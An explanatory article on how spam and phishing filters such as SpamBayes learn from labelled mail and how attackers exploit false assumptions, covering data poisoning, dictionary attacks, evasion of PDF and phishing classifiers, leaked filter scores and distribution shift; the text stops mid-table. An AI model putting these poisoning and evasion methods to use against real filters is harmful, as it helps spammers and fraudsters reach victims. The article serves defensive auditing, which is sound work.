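# When a spam filter's training data is wrong or unrepresentative, and how attackers use it

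## How a spam filter learns from labelled mail, and what it takes for granted

A spam filter sorts incoming email into spam, which the recipient does not want, and ham, which is legitimate mail. A false positive is ham that the filter treats as spam, and a false negative is spam that it treats as ham.

Many filters get their sorting rule by supervised learning. People label a collection of past messages "spam" or "ham", and these messages form the training sample. A learning algorithm then selects, from some family of possible rules, the one that best predicts those labels. The filter applies that rule to the live mail, the unlabelled messages it receives in use. This procedure does not check that the labels are right or that the live mail will resemble the training sample. The people who run the filter must ensure both, and an attacker may benefit from making either one false.

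SpamBayes is a free filter that Tim Peters and other programmers in the Python community began in August 2002. It is a convenient example because its whole rule comes from counting words and fits into a few formulas.

### From hand-written rules to counted words

The obvious way to write a spam filter is to find a telltale feature of spam and write a rule against it. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described spending about six months writing such rules. Early progress was easy. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives, which Graham thought most users would find about ten times worse than receiving spam.

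Graham then wrote a statistical program that counted every word in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and used the counts to give each word a spam probability. It judged a new message by the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from neutral. The counts revealed clues that no rule-writer would have listed, such as the string "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. Graham reported that the program missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives.

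The idea predated the essay, and Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, credited two papers from 1998. The more effective of their filters caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives after training on only 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages. By 2003 Graham's filter had also produced false positives, five in about 7,740 legitimate messages, but Graham warned that the sample was too small to trust the rate. Graham told an interviewer for USENIX, the computing association, that the essay's contribution was a variant that worked well and was easy to implement.

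SpamBayes grew directly out of Graham's work. It was first meant to filter the mailing lists at python.org, according to Meyer in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes*. The developers soon found that Graham's way of combining word probabilities gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1, even when the filter was wrong, so they couldn't use the scores to tell which verdicts were doubtful. They switched to a method proposed by Gary Robinson, according to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*.

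### How SpamBayes scores a message

The program first splits each message into tokens. A token is usually a word, but it may also be part of a web address or of the message's header, the block of lines that records sender, route and date. SpamBayes treats a word in the subject line as a different token from the same word in the body. The program then counts how many training messages contain each token, counting each message only once even if the token is repeated in it.

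From these counts comes a raw score for each token w. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training sample, and n_S and n_H the numbers of each that contain w. The formula, as Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set it out in 2008, is

p(w) = N_H·n_S / (N_H·n_S + N_S·n_H).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by N_S·N_H gives the score as the token's frequency among spam divided by the sum of its frequencies among spam and ham. In a training sample of 1,000 spam and 500 ham messages, a token that occurs in 200 of the spam and 20 of the ham has frequencies of 0.20 and 0.04, so its score is 0.20/0.24, or 0.83. A plain count would give a higher figure, 0.91, because 200 of the 220 messages with the token are spam.

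The formula deliberately leaves out the base rate, which here is the share of all mail that is spam. Robinson explained in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* that the score estimates the probability that a message with the token would be spam if half of all mail were spam, so that each message is judged by its own contents and not by how much spam its recipient gets.

Rare tokens need a correction. A token that has appeared in a single spam message and nowhere else gets a raw score of 1, which would mean certainty from one observation. Robinson therefore mixes the raw score with a prior guess x, to which a number s gives weight. If m training messages contain the token, the smoothed score is

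f(w) = (s·x + m·p(w)) / (s + m).

With Robinson's suggested starting values, x = 0.5 and s = 1, the token seen once in spam and never in ham scores 0.75. Once it has appeared in ten spam messages and no ham, it scores 0.95. A token that never appeared in the training mail scores 0.5.

According to Nelson and colleagues, SpamBayes then uses at most 150 tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. Peters (2003), in *Back to language issue (long)*, a message to the project's mailing list, noted that this cut-off also stops senders from exploiting gibberish words, which are unknown to the filter and so have no effect on the score.

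To combine the chosen tokens, the program uses a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of independent tests. If k numbers fell independently and evenly between 0 and 1, then −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms would follow a known curve, the chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Let C be the cumulative form of that curve, which gives the probability of a value no larger than the one observed. SpamBayes computes

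H = 1 − C(−2·Σ ln f(w)),

and then S, by the same formula with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). A message full of ham-like tokens has many small values of f(w). Their logarithms add up to far more than chance would produce, and H falls towards 0. A message full of spam-like tokens does the same to S. The final score is

I = (1 + H − S) / 2,

which lies near 0 for ham and near 1 for spam. (The letters are a trap for anyone who compares sources. For Nelson and for Robinson a low H points to ham, whereas on the project's own page a high H does.)

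A message with three counted tokens, scoring 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, gives H = 0.993 and S = 0.032, so I = 0.98. Adding three equally strong ham tokens, scoring 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, makes H equal S, so I is exactly 0.5. Robinson's real-life example of such a message is a spam that one friend forwards to another in a conversation about spam. The evidence is strong on both sides, so a middling score seems right.

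The filter uses two thresholds to label a message from its score. It labels the message ham if the score is up to the lower threshold, spam if it is above the upper one, and "unsure" if it is in between. Nelson and colleagues give the defaults as 0.15 and 0.9. Meyer puts the lower default at 0.20, as does Hindle in *An Introduction to the Spambayes Project*, and users can change both thresholds. The unsure range is lopsided because its designers feared false positives more than false negatives. Typically, 1 to 5% of messages fall in this range.

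A filter's error rate depends on how the third verdict, "unsure", is counted. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, group "unsure" with ham in their general analysis because the user will see both. Nelson and colleagues regard ham marked "unsure" as nearly as bad as a false positive, since a filter that is unsure of everything saves the user no time. An auditor has to choose one convention before quoting an error rate.

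The formulas also treat tokens as independent, although a message that contains "sex" is more likely than others to contain "porn". Robinson argued that this false assumption mostly helps, because correlated tokens push a message's score towards one extreme or the other, which is useful in a filter. But the SpamBayes developers found that, because tokens from web formatting occur together, a single formatted spam message made legitimate formatted mail look like spam too. They got their best results by stripping out most of the formatting. This flaw is in the model of a message, so a filter can have it even when its training data are perfect.

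### Two assumptions about the data

Write x for a message, y for its ground truth, meaning the class it really belongs to, and z for the label it carries in the training sample. In the notation of Barreno and colleagues, P_T is the probability distribution from which the training messages come and P_E the distribution of live mail. The filter then relies on two things:

- **True labels.** For every message in the training sample, z = y.
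- **Stationarity.** The pairs (x, y) in the training sample are independent draws from the distribution of live mail, so that P_T = P_E.

A large enough sample that meets the second condition will be representative, with each kind of message about as frequent in it as in live mail. Textbooks often state the two conditions as one. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), for instance, treats each message and its label as a pair drawn from one unknown distribution, the same one that will supply future mail. Keeping the conditions separate is useful because either can fail without the other, and each needs a different check. Hindle's advice to SpamBayes users amounts to the same two conditions, since it tells them not to train on old mail and to take care not to train spam as ham or the reverse.

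In theory, SpamBayes requires slightly less than full stationarity. Its token score divides by the size of each class, so the share of spam in the training sample need not match the share in live mail, as long as the training spam resembles live spam and the training ham resembles live ham. But the project's own testers found that an unbalanced training sample caused trouble, and that greater imbalance caused more.

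How much does it cost when the assumptions fail? Fix a trained filter F, and let A be the set of all pairs (x, y) that it gets wrong, those with F(x) ≠ y. Its error on the training distribution is P_T(A), and its error on live mail is P_E(A). Let d be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest gap |P_E(B) − P_T(B)| that any set B of messages and classes can show. Since A is one such set,

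P_E(A) = P_T(A) + [P_E(A) − P_T(A)] ≤ P_T(A) + d.

Live error is at most the error on the training distribution plus the distance between the distributions.

False labels enter through the first term. Nobody who tests a filter observes y; they compare its verdicts with z. Wherever F(x) differs from the truth, either F(x) differs from the label or the label differs from the truth. Hence P_T(A) is at most the measured error plus the share of false labels, and

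live error ≤ measured error + share of false labels + d.

If a filter has a measured error of 2%, 1% of the labels in its sample are false, and the distance between the training distribution and live mail is 5%, then the filter errs on at most 8% of live mail. The error must be measured on messages that come from the training distribution but were not used for training, and on enough of them that chance has little effect. Error measured on the training messages themselves is usually too low.

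The inequality applies only to the average error over all mail, with both kinds of error counted together. If half of live mail is ham, an overall error of 8% could consist entirely of false positives, in which case the filter would mark about one in six legitimate messages as spam.

The inequality also takes the filter as given, so it doesn't limit how much bad data can affect the choice of filter. Suppose that an attacker's messages make up 1% of the training sample and the rest is faithful. Then d is at most 0.01. But in an experiment by Nelson and colleagues, attack messages in that proportion led SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of ham. The inequality still holds, because the attack produced a filter that was bad on the training distribution too, which made the first term much larger.

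Barreno and colleagues report an older theorem, by Kearns and Li, on how much of the training data an attacker must control in the worst case. An attacker with free control over a share β of the training examples can generally prevent a learner from reaching an error rate as low as ε if β is at least ε/(1 + ε). For a target error rate of 5%, that share is about 4.8%. The theorem assumes a formal model of learning that not every filter fits.

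### Accidents and attacks

The stationarity assumption can fail without an attacker, as the SpamBayes developers found. Several people trained the filter on current spam and older saved ham, and it learned to treat any message dated 2001 as ham. The formula was working correctly, since it gives a token that appears in 500 ham messages and no spam a smoothed score of 0.001, about the strongest evidence of ham it can produce. But here the date reflected only when people had saved their mail. The project's first tests had a similar defect, because the ham came from a busy mailing list and the spam came from elsewhere. The headers identified the source so consistently that the developers at first ignored headers altogether.

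Distribution shift, meaning any difference between the training distribution and that of live mail, includes both such accidents and deliberate interference, and d is defined the same way for both. When the year turns or a user changes jobs, live mail changes for reasons unrelated to the filter's weaknesses, and the filter may still classify many of the affected messages correctly. An attacker targets those weaknesses. Barreno and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker's procedure takes the training data and the finished filter as inputs and returns the distribution of live mail, so P_E depends on F. (How much the attacker really knows about either input varies from case to case.) The new messages fall in A, the region where the filter errs, and live error can rise to the highest value the inequality allows.

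Retraining on ham and spam from the same months permanently fixes the problem with the year 2001, but a fix aimed at a spammer may not last, because a spammer who finds a message blocked will try another wording. A spammer could also have exploited the accidental flaw. The sender writes a message's date, so a spammer who knew that those filters treated 2001 as a sign of ham could have sent mail dated 2001 to get past them.

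### What an attacker may be after

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems by three properties, and their 2010 paper applied the scheme to spam in detail. One property is the attacker's influence over the filter. A *causative* attack, more commonly called data poisoning, changes the data the filter learns from. An *exploratory* attack leaves the training alone and targets the trained filter, mainly through evasion, which means altering a message until the filter misclassifies it. Another property is the kind of harm. An *integrity* attack is meant to cause false negatives, which let spam through, while an *availability* attack is usually meant to cause false positives, which block legitimate mail. The table gives an example of each combination, adapted from the 2010 paper.

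| | Let spam in (integrity) | Keep ham out (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| **Change the training sample (causative)** | Send harmless mail that contains the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the filter learns them as ham | Send spam stuffed with ordinary words, so that the filter learns them as spam |
| **Work on the finished filter (exploratory)** | Swap telltale words for synonyms | Send spam under the victim's forged address, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |

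The attack in the top left cell sounds the most far-fetched, and the paper gives a toy example of it. The pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" uses the same words as the innocent message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only notes which words are present cannot tell them apart. If it trains on the second message as ham, the first is more likely to get through.

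The bottom right cell fits least well, since a flood of bounces doesn't require any misclassification. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this type on the learning part of a system, and suspected that there are easier ways to disrupt a service without touching its training. The meaning of "availability" has also narrowed. In the 2006 paper, an availability attack caused so many errors of both kinds that the system became useless.

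Nelson and colleagues give two motives for causing false positives. A company bidding for a contract may want its rivals' bids to go to the spam folder. A spammer gains if the filter blocks so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off and all the spam arrives. Getting messages into the training data need not be hard, because anyone can send mail to a known address, and an organisation that retrains on everything it receives will train on that mail too.

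The remaining property is specificity, which Barreno and colleagues treat as a spectrum. At one end, an *indiscriminate* attack succeeds with any error of the desired kind, whether that is any spam delivered or any ham lost. At the other end, a *targeted* attack is aimed at one message or a narrow class of them. The spammer who wants the filter switched off needs an indiscriminate attack, and enough errors to make that happen are hard to overlook. The rival bidder needs a targeted attack, and hiding a single bid among 10,000 live messages raises the filter's error rate by a hundredth of a percentage point.

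## Writing down the assumptions and asking who could break each one

It is safer for an auditor to start from the filter's assumptions, because a well-aimed attack can go undetected in error rates. The auditor writes each assumption as a statement that could be false, then asks who could make it false, how much money or effort they would need, which error the filter would then make, what they would gain, and what the filter's operators would see.

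Each assumption has to be specific enough to check. "The training data are good" is too vague. Someone can check "fewer than 1 in 200 of the messages labelled ham are really spam" by drawing 600 of those messages at random and reading them. If the true share were 1 in 200 or higher, the chance of finding no spam among the 600 would be at most 5%.

### What a learned filter assumes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) separates assumptions of the model from assumptions about the data. Model assumptions concern the way a filter represents a message. SpamBayes, for example, treats each token as independent evidence and counts only the tokens that are present. If a colleague's emails always end with the same signature, SpamBayes does not count its absence from a forged email as evidence.

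According to Huang and colleagues, the second assumption lets a few added messages change a rare token's score a lot, because few training messages contain that token. This weakness and the independence assumption together expose the filter to dictionary attacks, which train it to treat thousands of ordinary words as signs of spam.

The two assumptions about the data are that the distribution of mail stays the same over time (stationarity) and that each message is drawn independently. They can fail separately. A spammer who rewrites a sales pitch breaks the first by changing the distribution of live mail. A spammer who plans a hundred messages as a set and gets the filter to train on them also breaks the second, because those training messages depend on one another.

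Designers accept such assumptions because they reduce the amount of training data a filter needs. A filter that knows 50,000 tokens and treats them as independent has 50,000 scores to estimate. If it also scored every pair of tokens, it would have about 1.25 billion more to estimate, and most of those pairs would never occur in the training sample. Huang and colleagues describe a general trade-off between a learning procedure's efficiency and its robustness when its assumptions fail. A procedure with weaker assumptions gives an attacker less to exploit, but it may need more data.

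The weight s that SpamBayes gives to its prior guess about a token illustrates the trade-off. With s = 1, a single spam message moves an unknown token's score from 0.5 to 0.75. With s = 10, the same message moves it only to 0.545, which is inside the range that SpamBayes ignores, and the score doesn't leave that range until the third message. An attacker then needs three messages instead of one to make the filter count the token, but so does an honest user who wants the filter to learn a new spam word.

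David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, gave a talk called *Classifiers Under Attack* at a USENIX conference (Evans, 2017). He showed the usual diagram of supervised learning with a single caption, "Assumption: Training Data is Representative", and spent the rest of the talk on breaking that assumption.

Evans, Weilin Xu and Yanjun Qi attacked two classifiers that detect malicious PDF files, with accuracies of 99.76% and 99.96%. Their program started with 500 malicious files and randomly deleted parts of them or inserted parts of harmless files. It opened each variant in a virtual machine to check that it still behaved maliciously, kept the variants the classifier rated least suspicious, and changed those again. For each classifier, the program eventually turned all 500 files into working variants that escaped detection. A single insertion was enough to get 162 of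 the files past one of the classifiers.

The accuracy figures were correct for files like those in the test collections, but the attacker sent other kinds of files. Retraining was not an easy fix, because one round on the evasive variants raised one classifier's false positive rate from zero to 78% on one collection of harmless files and 30% on another.

### Older roots in security engineering

Security engineers looked for false assumptions long before anyone attacked a spam filter. *Uncovering Assumptions in Information Security* (Bishop and Armstrong, 2005) describes all of computer security as resting on assumptions, for example that administrators are honest and that a patch doesn't break something else. If an assumption is wrong, the system is vulnerable.

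One assumption that people have questioned since the nineteenth century is that the attacker doesn't know how the system works. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about military ciphers in 1883, and Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Cryptographers therefore publish their algorithms and keep only a key secret.

Huang and colleagues apply the principle to each thing an attacker might know about a learned filter. They assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, and anyone can read SpamBayes's source code. The features are often easy to guess, since many text filters count words. The training data are more likely to stay private, but spammers know the spam they sent and probably the language the victim writes in. Huang and colleagues also warn that an audit may be too pessimistic if it assumes an attacker who knows the algorithm,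 the features and all the data, because that attacker could rebuild the filter exactly.

The practice of listing suspected weaknesses and checking them one by one comes from penetration testing, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its flaws. Clark Weissman developed the flaw hypothesis method for this work in the early 1970s, and Richard Linde described it in a 1975 paper, *Operating System Penetration*. Weissman (1995) sets out a version in the *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*. The team first lists suspected flaws, then tests each one, mostly on paper and sometimes on a running machine. For each confirmed flaw, it looks for a general cause that may have produced others. Finally, it recommends a repair or some outside control.

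Weissman lists ten productive sources of suspected weaknesses, including the system's initial conditions and assumptions. These "abound in secure system design, but are not documented well", and if a user can make one of them false, the argument that the system is secure may no longer hold. The method can also be quick. In a study of an IBM operating system that Weissman quotes, testers found more than twenty weaknesses in under ten hours of work.

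A class of twelve students at the University of Michigan used the method on the university's operating system, with the computing centre's consent. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, describes one flaw that has a close counterpart in spam filtering. A system routine received a list of memory addresses from a user's program, checked that each address lay in the user's own area, and then wrote its results to those addresses. Because the list itself lay in the user's area, a user could make the routine's first result overwrite the second address after the check, so that the second result landed in protected memory. The programmers had assumed that the address the routine checked was the address it would use. A spam filter relies on a similar assumption when it reads a message's source code, because the recipient sees the page that the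 mail program makes from that code.

The protected memory held the user's identity and privileges, so anyone who could write to it could take over the machine. Until shortly before the study, its only protection was that ordinary users had little or no documentation of the system's internals. Once the students saw how much depended on this memory, they stopped dividing their effort evenly and concentrated on ways to reach it.

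### A table for one filter

Take an imaginary company that runs one SpamBayes filter for all its staff. Every week the filter retrains on all the mail the company has received, using labels from staff who move messages into or out of the spam folder. Before each release, someone tests the new filter on messages held back from the same week's mail. The filter makes at least six assumptions:

| Assumption | Who can make it false | What it costs them | Error that follows, and their gain | What the company would see |
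|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next week's mail will come from the same distribution as the training sample | Any sender; also a new season or a new customer | A reworded message | Mostly false negatives; people read the spam | More "unsure" verdicts, more unknown tokens, complaints |
| Every training label is true | Careless staff; a dishonest insider; an outsider who sends garbled copies of business mail that staff take for spam | Little for an insider; some guesswork for an outsider | Mostly false positives; a rival's mail disappears | Nothing, until a second person relabels a sample |
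| Training messages are independent draws | Anyone who knows a company address | A batch of messages, perhaps a hundred in a sample of 10,000 | False positives; staff give up on the filter | A cluster of long or oddly similar messages in one week's mail |
| Each token is independent evidence | Any sender who adds words typical of ham | A paragraph of text, and guesses about which words work | False negatives; people read the spam | Messages with strong evidence on both sides and scores near 0.5 |
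| The text the filter parses is the text the reader sees | Any sender who hides text or puts the pitch in a picture | A few lines of code, or one image | False negatives; people read the spam | Nothing unusual, unless someone compares the parsed text with the displayed message |
| The test data are clean | Anyone who can get mail into the training sample, since the test messages come from the same mail | Nothing extra | No new error, but a damaged filter may pass its test, so the attack lasts longer | Good test results while complaints grow |

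The last row deserves early attention for the same reason the Michigan students concentrated on one area of memory. A company usually checks the other assumptions by measuring the filter's errors on its test data. If those data are wrong, several of the other warning signs become unreliable.

The table holds only for this company. Huang and colleagues note that people who filter their own mail have little reason to mislabel it on purpose. Outsiders would have to trick them, and it is harder to make someone accept spam as ham than to make them throw out a strange-looking message. That is why the errors expected in the second row are mostly false positives. At a free webmail service, many account holders may be spammers, who can label their own spam as ham. Even with identical software, the second row would then list a different attacker, less effort and mostly false negatives.

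According to Huang and colleagues, a sender completely controls a message's content, only partly controls its route and arrival time, and has no control over the information that mail servers add on the way. An assumption about the words in a message is therefore easier to break than an assumption about the header lines that the company's own server writes.

The attacker's effort is the hardest column to fill in. For attacks on training, Huang and colleagues count the messages the attacker must insert, assuming the attacker can write anything in them. For evasion, researchers often count queries, the trial inputs the attacker submits. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) shows how misleading that count can be. It describes a contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, to get them past seven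 detectors. The winning team used 320 queries, but its two members took 42 days, while a contestant working alone used 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

Evasion can also make the message less effective. A spammer who misspells every telltale word may reach more inboxes but sell less, and those lost sales count as a cost of evasion.

### When a false assumption is worth attacking

An assumption is an attack point only if someone can make it false for less than they would gain. That gain depends on the attacker. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages, 2% reach an inbox, and each delivered message earns a tenth of a cent on average. A new wording that raises delivery to 10% gets 80,000 more messages through and earns another $80, which may pay for an hour's work. Corrupting one person's filter to get one more message through earns a tenth of a cent. But for a company competing for a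 $100,000 contract, raising its chance of winning by even one percentage point is worth $1,000, so corrupting one person's filter to hide a rival's bid could pay.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that research on attacks has paid too little attention to economics. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that 27% did not mention economics and only 20% included experiments on real systems. Many attacks in this literature use gradients, which show how to change an input to move a model's output most efficiently. To use them, the attacker needs either detailed knowledge of the model or many chances to query it.

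Real systems are often harder to attack. At Facebook, where one of the paper's authors worked, a spammer had to get past checks for automated behaviour, for fake or stolen accounts and for unusual activity before the content classifier became the main obstacle. Blocked spammers usually couldn't tell which layer had stopped them. If a filter sits behind such layers, any estimate of the effort needed to break one of its assumptions must include the effort of getting past them.

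Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, add that researchers often rule out ordinary defences, such as watching for suspicious behaviour. They also examine a published attack on a hospital's system for detecting improper access to patient records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse who knows everything about the detection model and at least part of the access log. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that 30% of one week's log would be about 24,700 entries, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only 140 and would somehow have to work out the rest.

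Their own experiment used an image classifier. An attack that used only the classifier's outputs needed between 63 and 72 queries on average, and successive queries were very similar. A detector that stored the last 50 queries and looked for near-duplicates caught between 76% and 87% of these attacks, depending on how the classifier had been trained. Attackers could hide by mixing in enough innocent queries, but they had to send those extra queries and guess how many the detector stored.

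This criticism applies to some spam filters more than others. A company that receives seventy near-copies of one message can notice them, but a spammer can avoid being noticed by downloading SpamBayes and testing messages on a private copy. That copy will lack the victim's training mail, so the results will only partly apply to the victim's filter.

The best reply to the critics is their own evidence, which shows that attackers can succeed without being sophisticated. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had trouble classifying in July 2022 to find 100 that seemed designed to evade it. The attackers had blurred or cropped logos, changed how the company's name looked, or left the name out. In a few cases they misspelled words such as "password". The researchers concluded that these tricks were unlikely to come from gradient calculations,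 though they could not rule it out.

That sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would exclude any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. It is good evidence that low-effort attacks are common, but weaker evidence that high-effort ones are rare.

Evans gives an example from email in which adding one harmless line of code to the scripts in malicious PDFs, and padding each file to about seven megabytes, got 179 of 380 files past Gmail's classifier. An attacker who knows such a method doesn't need to know anything about the model or query it many times.

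The criticism supports keeping the table but ranking its rows by how much effort and money each attack takes and how much the attacker gains. For the company, rewording, added ham words and hidden text come first because any spammer can use them. The ranking can go out of date. The next attacker may only have to download an attack that took an expert months to develop, so a row that looks too difficult or expensive today should stay in the table with a review date.

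### The assumption that nobody wrote down

A list covers only the assumptions that someone thought of. The Michigan students tried to examine every part of their system, but Hebbard and colleagues acknowledge that no study is guaranteed to find all the flaws, or even a given fraction of them.

Eykholt and colleagues recount that researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security discovered that Proofpoint, an email security company, was attaching its spam model's outputs to the headers of the emails it scanned. The researchers sent the service a large number of emails, collected the scores and trained a copy of the model, which they used to design messages that would get past the original. "Senders cannot read the filter's scores" would have been a useful row in Proofpoint's table of assumptions, but an auditor could easily have missed it because it is not an assumption of the learning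 algorithm and cannot be found by studying the formulas.

Bishop and Armstrong report that Dorothy Denning, a computer security researcher, had never seen anyone break into a computer through a flaw in the system's formal model. The intruders had always used a flaw in how people had built or operated the system. Attacks on learned filters are a partial exception, since a dictionary attack does exploit the model. Even so, an auditor should follow a message through the whole system, from the server that receives it to the person who labels it, and write down the assumptions made at each step.

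Incident reviews help because they start from a known failure. Weissman puts past experience with flaws in similar systems first among the ten sources of suspicions. After each serious error, whether caused by an attack or an accident, the reviewer can ask which assumption would have had to hold for the filter to classify the message correctly. If that assumption isn't in the table, the reviewer adds it. The SpamBayes developers might never have thought to write "the year in a message's date has nothing to do with how we collected our mail", but they could add it once their filters had learned to treat 2001 as a sign of ham.

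One incident may also point to similar flaws elsewhere. The Michigan students found the same address-checking flaw in several routines, and Weissman's method has a separate stage for finding related flaws. If message headers leaked the filter's scores, a reviewer would check whether bounce messages or error reports reveal them too.

Public records are a poor substitute for a company's own. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of failures. The word "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice or report them. Any review will miss attacks that nobody notices, which may include one that sends a bid to a spam folder.

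For each new row, the filter's designers can either adopt a more realistic assumption or add a procedure that protects the old one, two remedies that Bishop and Armstrong describe. A company in Proofpoint's position could design its filter on the assumption that spammers know their scores, or it could remove the scores from every message that leaves its servers and regularly send itself test mail to check that they are gone.

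## Checking whether the training mail resembles the mail to come

The first row of the imaginary company's table assumes that next week's mail will come from the same distribution as the training sample. An auditor can't tell how many of a filter's errors senders are causing on purpose without measuring how much mail changes on its own.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x again be a message and y its true class. The distribution of mail, P(x, y), is the product of how often each message occurs, P(x), and how likely that message is to be spam, P(y|x). It is also the product of the base rate of spam, P(y), and the mix of messages within each class, P(x|y). Distribution shift can change any of these factors.

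*A shift in the messages*, which textbooks call covariate shift, changes P(x) but not P(y|x). For example, if the company opens an office in Munich, orders and spam start to arrive in German. What counts as spam hasn't changed, but SpamBayes ignores most of the words because they weren't in its training data.

*A shift in the base rate*, or label shift, changes P(y) but not P(x|y). Suppose the company normally gets 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages a day. Over Christmas its customers write less, and legitimate messages fall to 100 a day while spam stays at 500. The base rate of spam rises from 50% to 83%, although the messages within each class are the same kind as before.

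*Concept shift* is a change in P(y|x), the probability that a given message counts as spam. Staff who subscribed to a supplier's newsletter for one project may want it blocked when the project ends, even though the newsletter hasn't changed.

When the base rate changes, moving the filter's threshold is often enough. To handle the German mail, the filter needs labelled German examples. The unwanted newsletter is the hardest case to detect, because the unlabelled mail hasn't changed and only new labels can reveal the problem.

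Old corpora may also suffer from concept shift. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2026) had two language models sort 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid mail. The emails were 3,300 real messages, most of them from public corpora, and six rewritten versions of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on phishing but recognised only 29% of the spam and classified most of the rest as valid. The researchers point out that modern inboxes put a lot of promotional mail in separate categories, so a message labelled spam twenty years ago might not count as spam now.

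### Where the common corpora come from

Ham is harder to collect than spam because few people will publish their correspondence. Researchers have therefore reused the same few collections for about twenty years.

| Collection | Source of the mail | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Enron | Mailboxes of about 150 people at a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. The usual version for testing filters combines ham from six of them with spam from elsewhere | Anyone outside one American company around the year 2000 |
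| SpamAssassin | About 6,000 messages from the early 2000s; the ham comes from technical mailing lists, newsletters and personal mail | Most office workers, and nearly everything sent since |
| TREC | Several corpora built for a series of text-retrieval conferences. The 2005 one relies heavily on Enron ham; the 2007 one holds what a single server received in three months | Users of any other server |
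| Nazario | Phishing that the security researcher Jose Nazario collected over many years | All ham, and phishing aimed at other kinds of recipient |
| Honeypots | Mail to addresses that nobody uses, planted where address-harvesting programs will find them | All ham, and attacks on a particular person or through a colleague's stolen account |
| User reports | Suspicious messages that recipients noticed and forwarded | Messages that an earlier filter stopped, and those that fooled the reader |

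*E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 papers on phishing detection and found that the vast majority relied on the same eight datasets. These are in English and, apart from Nazario's, consist mostly of mail from before 2010. Several mix ordinary spam with phishing. Recent papers still test phishing detectors on SpamAssassin, which includes a message offering a holiday and a Pentium PC. Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui argue in *PhishLLM* that the concentration on English leaves speakers of other languages, such as Japanese, more vulnerable to targeted attacks.

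*MeAJOR Corpus* (Mendes, Maia and Praça, 2025) merges several collections to cover more kinds of mail. But merging can give a filter an easier problem than its designers intended.

### Learning the source instead of the class

Suppose all the ham in a training sample comes from Enron and all the phishing from Nazario. The word "Enron", the names of the company's managers and its trading jargon then occur in thousands of legitimate messages and hardly any phishing, so they are strong evidence of ham. A filter can use them to separate the two collections almost perfectly while learning very little about phishing. The SpamBayes filters that treated a 2001 date as a sign of ham had a smaller version of this problem.

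Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, trained simple word-based classifiers to identify which of six public corpora a message came from, and the classifiers were right 97% to 98% of the time. They also found that their phishing detectors relied partly on corpus markers, dates, domain names and headers. Toth and colleagues' survey lists two of the six corpora, Nazario and Nigerian Fraud, as containing only phishing, so a detector that recognises either source can label its messages correctly from the source alone.

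An auditor can run the same kind of test on a filter's own data. Take equal numbers of training messages and recent live messages, strip off any labels, and train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. Let B be the set of messages that it calls live. Its expected accuracy on new messages is

a = ½·P_E(B) + ½·[1 − P_T(B)] = ½ + ½·[P_E(B) − P_T(B)].

The last bracket can't exceed d, the total variation distance between the training distribution and live mail. Hence

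d ≥ 2a − 1.

If the second classifier is right 60% of the time, the distance d is at least 0.2. If it is right 98% of the time, d is at least 0.96, and the earlier guarantee, that live error is at most the training-distribution error plus d, becomes useless.

The two sets may differ in ways the filter ignores, so a large distance doesn't prove that the filter is bad. The auditor should give the second classifier only the tokens that the filter counts, see which of them separate the sets, and check whether the filter also treats those tokens as strong evidence of spam or ham. An accuracy near 50% may mean that the mail hasn't changed much or that the second classifier is weak. It can't rule out concept shift, because the test uses no labels.

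### What the base rate does to a good filter

A filter's recall is the share of the unwanted messages that it catches. Its precision is the share of the messages it flags that really are unwanted. The false-positive rate is the share of ham that it flags. If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = π·r / [π·r + (1 − π)·f].

A phishing filter's precision depends on how much of the mail is phishing. Suppose a filter has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and it receives 10,000 messages. If half are phishing, it catches 4,950 of them and flags 50 of the 5,000 legitimate ones, so its precision is 99%. If only 1% are phishing, the same filter catches 99 of the 100 phishing messages but also flags 99 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, so half of its warnings are false.

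| Phishing as a share of all mail | Phishing caught per 10,000 messages | Ham flagged | Precision |
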